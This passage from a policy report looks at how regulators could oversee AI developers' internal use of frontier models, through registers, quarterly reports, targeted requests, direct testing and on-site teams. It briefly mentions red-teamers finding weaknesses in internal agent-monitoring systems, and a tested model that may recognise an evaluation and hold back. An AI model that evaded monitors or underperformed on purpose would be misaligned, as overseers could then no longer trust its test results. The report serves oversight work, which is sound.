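| California | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; reports from some protected employees | No register, and no independent check on the summaries |
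| New York, from January 2027 | A register of large developers; confidential quarterly summaries; incident reports | Covers only models with some link to New York; no independent check |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Incident reports | No break-in by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition |
| UK | AISI's tests before and after release, by agreement | AISI began with no legal power to demand a model |
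| US federal government | Voluntary testing agreements and pledges; compulsory study orders and investigative demands from the Federal Trade Commission | The Commission has to know whom and what to ask |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A San Francisco developer that sells chatbots to New Yorkers has to register, but a model it uses only in its California offices may fall outside the law. If one employee used that model in a New York office, that would probably bring it under the law.

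New York may go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing power companies use.

### What developers could disclose

California and New York both ask for summaries of risk assessments, but neither law specifies much about what the summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap. They sort possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safeguards and internal governance, and would start with these:

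- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- broadly how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

Charnock and colleagues chose the questions on this shorter list partly because they would place little burden on companies. The list omits a question from the paper's longer set about which tasks staff give to internal models, so officials who want to know what the models are used for would have to add it back.

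Under one proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. These reports would be separate from the documents that accompany a new model, because research that never leads to a release would otherwise go unreported. The public would get a short summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the details.

### Starting with a register

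Officials could use these ideas in a sequence that starts with all twelve invented developers and narrows to the few that deserve close attention.

New York is taking about nine months to go from a signed law to a register of frontier AI developers. The governor signed the final law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to file, which gives them about seven weeks.

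*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires developers to file their names, offices, major owners and contacts, but they don't have to mention any models. The oversight office can require other information on the form, and developers must file again whenever that information changes materially. If the form asked for the strongest model that staff use, a developer would have to update its filing when it adopted a stronger one.

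A developer might argue in court that the legislature meant only the items it listed. The office could then try to make rules, which can include new reporting requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

Developers that fail to file, or to correct false information, face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to register. Small developers don't have to register, even if their models are powerful. A computing supplier's customer list, an incident or a product launch could reveal a developer that should have registered but didn't.

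### Standing reports

The first quarterly reports would arrive about three months after the register closes. They would show how each developer describes its own risks, and later reports would show what had changed. Developers would start using some models internally and release them between two reports. If staff use a model for six weeks before its release and reports are due every 90 days, the chance that a report is due in those six weeks is 42/90, or 47%. In the other 53% of cases, officials would hear about the model only after the public did, unless the developer reported the change early.

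Developers decide which changes are significant enough to report, which Kwon and Casper identify as a weakness of the reporting duty. A developer that reports only improvements of more than 10% could make twenty improvements of 2% each, for a total improvement of 49% (1.02²⁰ = 1.49), and report none of them. Officials can prevent this by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they reported, not with the version just before it.

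Developers' announcements can expose a false report. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic described its Mythos model as widely used inside the company late in development. If a developer told officials on 1 June that its staff had no model stronger than its public ones, then released a stronger one on 10 June, the report was almost certainly wrong. This check does not work for models the company never releases.

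New York bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an honest report would cost a developer $9 million in delays, a single lie would save it money even if it were certain to be caught. If the developer lied in all four reports in a year and the state treated each as a separate violation, it would owe at most $10 million, so honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of paying the full amount were above 90%. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead because their reports create a written record. Embarrassment may well deter a company that depends on its reputation, but the fines add little deterrence.

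### A narrow written request

Officials would then send all twelve developers the same questions about the past six months. In the earlier example, officials asked about every model that more than 100 employees could use, but that would miss a model that ten researchers use to run thousands of agents. Kwon and Casper suggest that laws could use a threshold based on the computing power used to run a model. Such a threshold is harder to game, though it may not track risk closely.

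The request might cover every family of models that used more than 1% of the developer's internal computing for running models. Asking about families matters because a developer can adapt one model into many variants. Eight variants at 0.5% each would all fall below the line, but together they use 4%. For each family, officials could ask:

- when staff began using it, and when the cyberattack tests finished;
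- which tasks it does, with the share of computing that goes to each;
- how it scored on two specified tests, next to the score of the strongest model the developer sells;
- which customer safeguards staff can switch off;
- what share of its changes to code and training data a person reviewed.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that regulators miss the judgements behind safety claims, such as what a developer treats as conclusive and when it stops testing. Officials could usefully add an open question asking each developer why it stopped testing its strongest internal model when it did. The answers would be hard to compare but might show that some developers stopped because of a deadline.

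Three months would cover a two-week trial, four weeks for replies, and six weeks for reading them and following up, though the EU's first round suggests that this is optimistic. Officials may catch some false answers by checking them against the developer's own quarterly reports, and can catch others by comparing the replies with one another.

### Comparing the few developers that matter

Suppose three of the twelve developers say they use a model stronger than any they sell. A fourth, developer D, says it does not, although it has as much computing power as the other three.

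| Developer | Weeks staff have used a stronger model | Changes a person reviewed | Tests finished before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 80% | Yes |
| B | 9 | 75% | Yes |
| C | 20 | 10% | No |
| D | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Developer C needs attention because it has used a strong model the longest and checks the least of that model's work. Developer D says it has had no gap between internal use and release. That may be true, since a company could release each model as soon as it is ready, but the other three developers have all had a gap, so D should explain why it has none.

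Comparing four developers might take six weeks. METR reviewed four in early 2026, which shows that an outside team can cover that many at once. The comparison would miss any weakness that all four share, such as not checking what their agents do overnight.

### Direct tests

Officials would now test C's strongest internal model and whichever model D says is its best. They could check the reported scores and try to get past the safeguards. A skilled person can learn a lot fairly quickly. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Two months seems reasonable for two developers, including the time to agree on access.

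If company C's model does much better in a test than C reported, C's written answer was wrong. A poor result is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test and held back. Company D could also hand over a model it already sells, so officials would learn nothing about a stronger one. Officials can make this harder by asking for usage records first and choosing the model themselves.

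### People on site

The last step is to send a small team to C and D for about three months. The team could compare what the developers wrote with what their staff do. If D's records showed that a quarter of its computing went to a model that D had left out of all its answers, officials would know that D's reporting had been false since its entry in the register. The team could also check whether C's reviewers read the changes they approve.

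Such a team would miss conversations it isn't invited to, and it could become too friendly with its hosts. Officials have no stronger tool for checking the team, so they would depend on employees, incidents and a second team that had not seen the first team's notes. No US state law in the table gives officials the right to place staff this way. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena.

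### How long the whole sequence takes

These are rough estimates for one round, assuming that the legal powers already exist.

| Step | Developers | Time | Staff time in person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 12 | 2 months | 4 |
| First standing reports | 12 | 3 months | 12 |
| Written request | 12 | 3 months | 48 |
| Comparison | 4 | 6 weeks | 24 |
| Direct tests | 2 | 2 months | 20 |
| People on site | 2 | 3 months | 56 |

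Done one after another, these steps take 14.5 months. Officials could save five months by sending the request while developers prepare their first reports, and by running the tests while the team is on site. Even 9.5 months is long enough for a developer to start using a model, release it and replace it. The first round would therefore teach officials more about how developers behave than about any particular model. Adding one question about internal models to the register would give them a rough answer after two months.

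The work adds up to 164 person-weeks, or about four people working full-time for 9.5 months. If the estimates are too low by a factor of three, it would take about twelve people over the same period.

### Staff, computing and access

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Twelve people would be a third of the unit, and the same people have to deal with every other question about general-purpose models.

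Pay makes hiring difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical staff, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes more |

The AI Office cannot match the companies, but the British figures show that a government employer can pay more than the EU does.

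New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The law sensibly has registered developers share the office's costs, so the office should be able to grow without a fight over the state budget each year.

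Testing also takes a lot of computing power. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for the AI Office's computing, and they worry about running sensitive tests on commercial clouds. Google, for instance, sells cloud computing and develops frontier models, so renting its computers to test its models or a rival's would be awkward. New York's new research centre will instead test powerful systems on the state's own computers, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

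Officials' own computing power is of little use unless the developer hands over the model's weights. Otherwise they have to test the model on the developer's computers, where the company can usually see their questions. Officials could hide the important questions among routine ones, or have the company agree to keep no record, though they could not easily verify that it had complied.

### Objections to wide powers

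Companies' secrets become easier to steal when regulators collect them. A model that speeds up research inside a company may be worth more than anything the company sells, and foreign governments would like to have it. If three regulators each hold a copy of the same report and each has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share reports among states. That would reduce the number of separate systems to protect, but a single breach could expose all the reports.

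Under New York's *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), only authorised staff can access reports on internal use, and the reports are exempt from the public records law. Regulators could further protect sensitive information by collecting less of it. They rarely need a copy of a model's weights, and they can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues raise a different kind of harm that these precautions would not prevent. If the public learned that one developer had moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might speed up too.

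The burden on developers is harder to judge because nobody has measured it. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company draws up its first list of internal models, but they did not estimate it. California and New York require identical safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can write one for both. In the sequence above, the intrusive steps apply to only two of the twelve developers, although the burden on those two would be heavy.

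The argument that wide powers are premature deserves more weight. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an internal model is. Officials who demand one too soon may push developers towards whatever is easiest to count, and Kwon and Casper warn that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that EU leaders have not decided whether to regulate more, partly because of the possible economic cost if other countries do not follow. But these are mostly objections to rules on conduct. Officials can ask when staff began using a model without deciding how dangerous it is, and the answers would help them choose a measure later.

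The main alternative is voluntary disclosure, which has produced real information. All four companies in METR's review gave it access to their strongest internal models. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic also disclosed a 24-hour period of alignment tests, which it ran before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. Developers that do good work have reasons to publish it, but Developer C, which had a person review 10% of its model's changes, would have good reason to keep quiet. Officials relying on published accounts would therefore probably write a rule based on Developers A and B.
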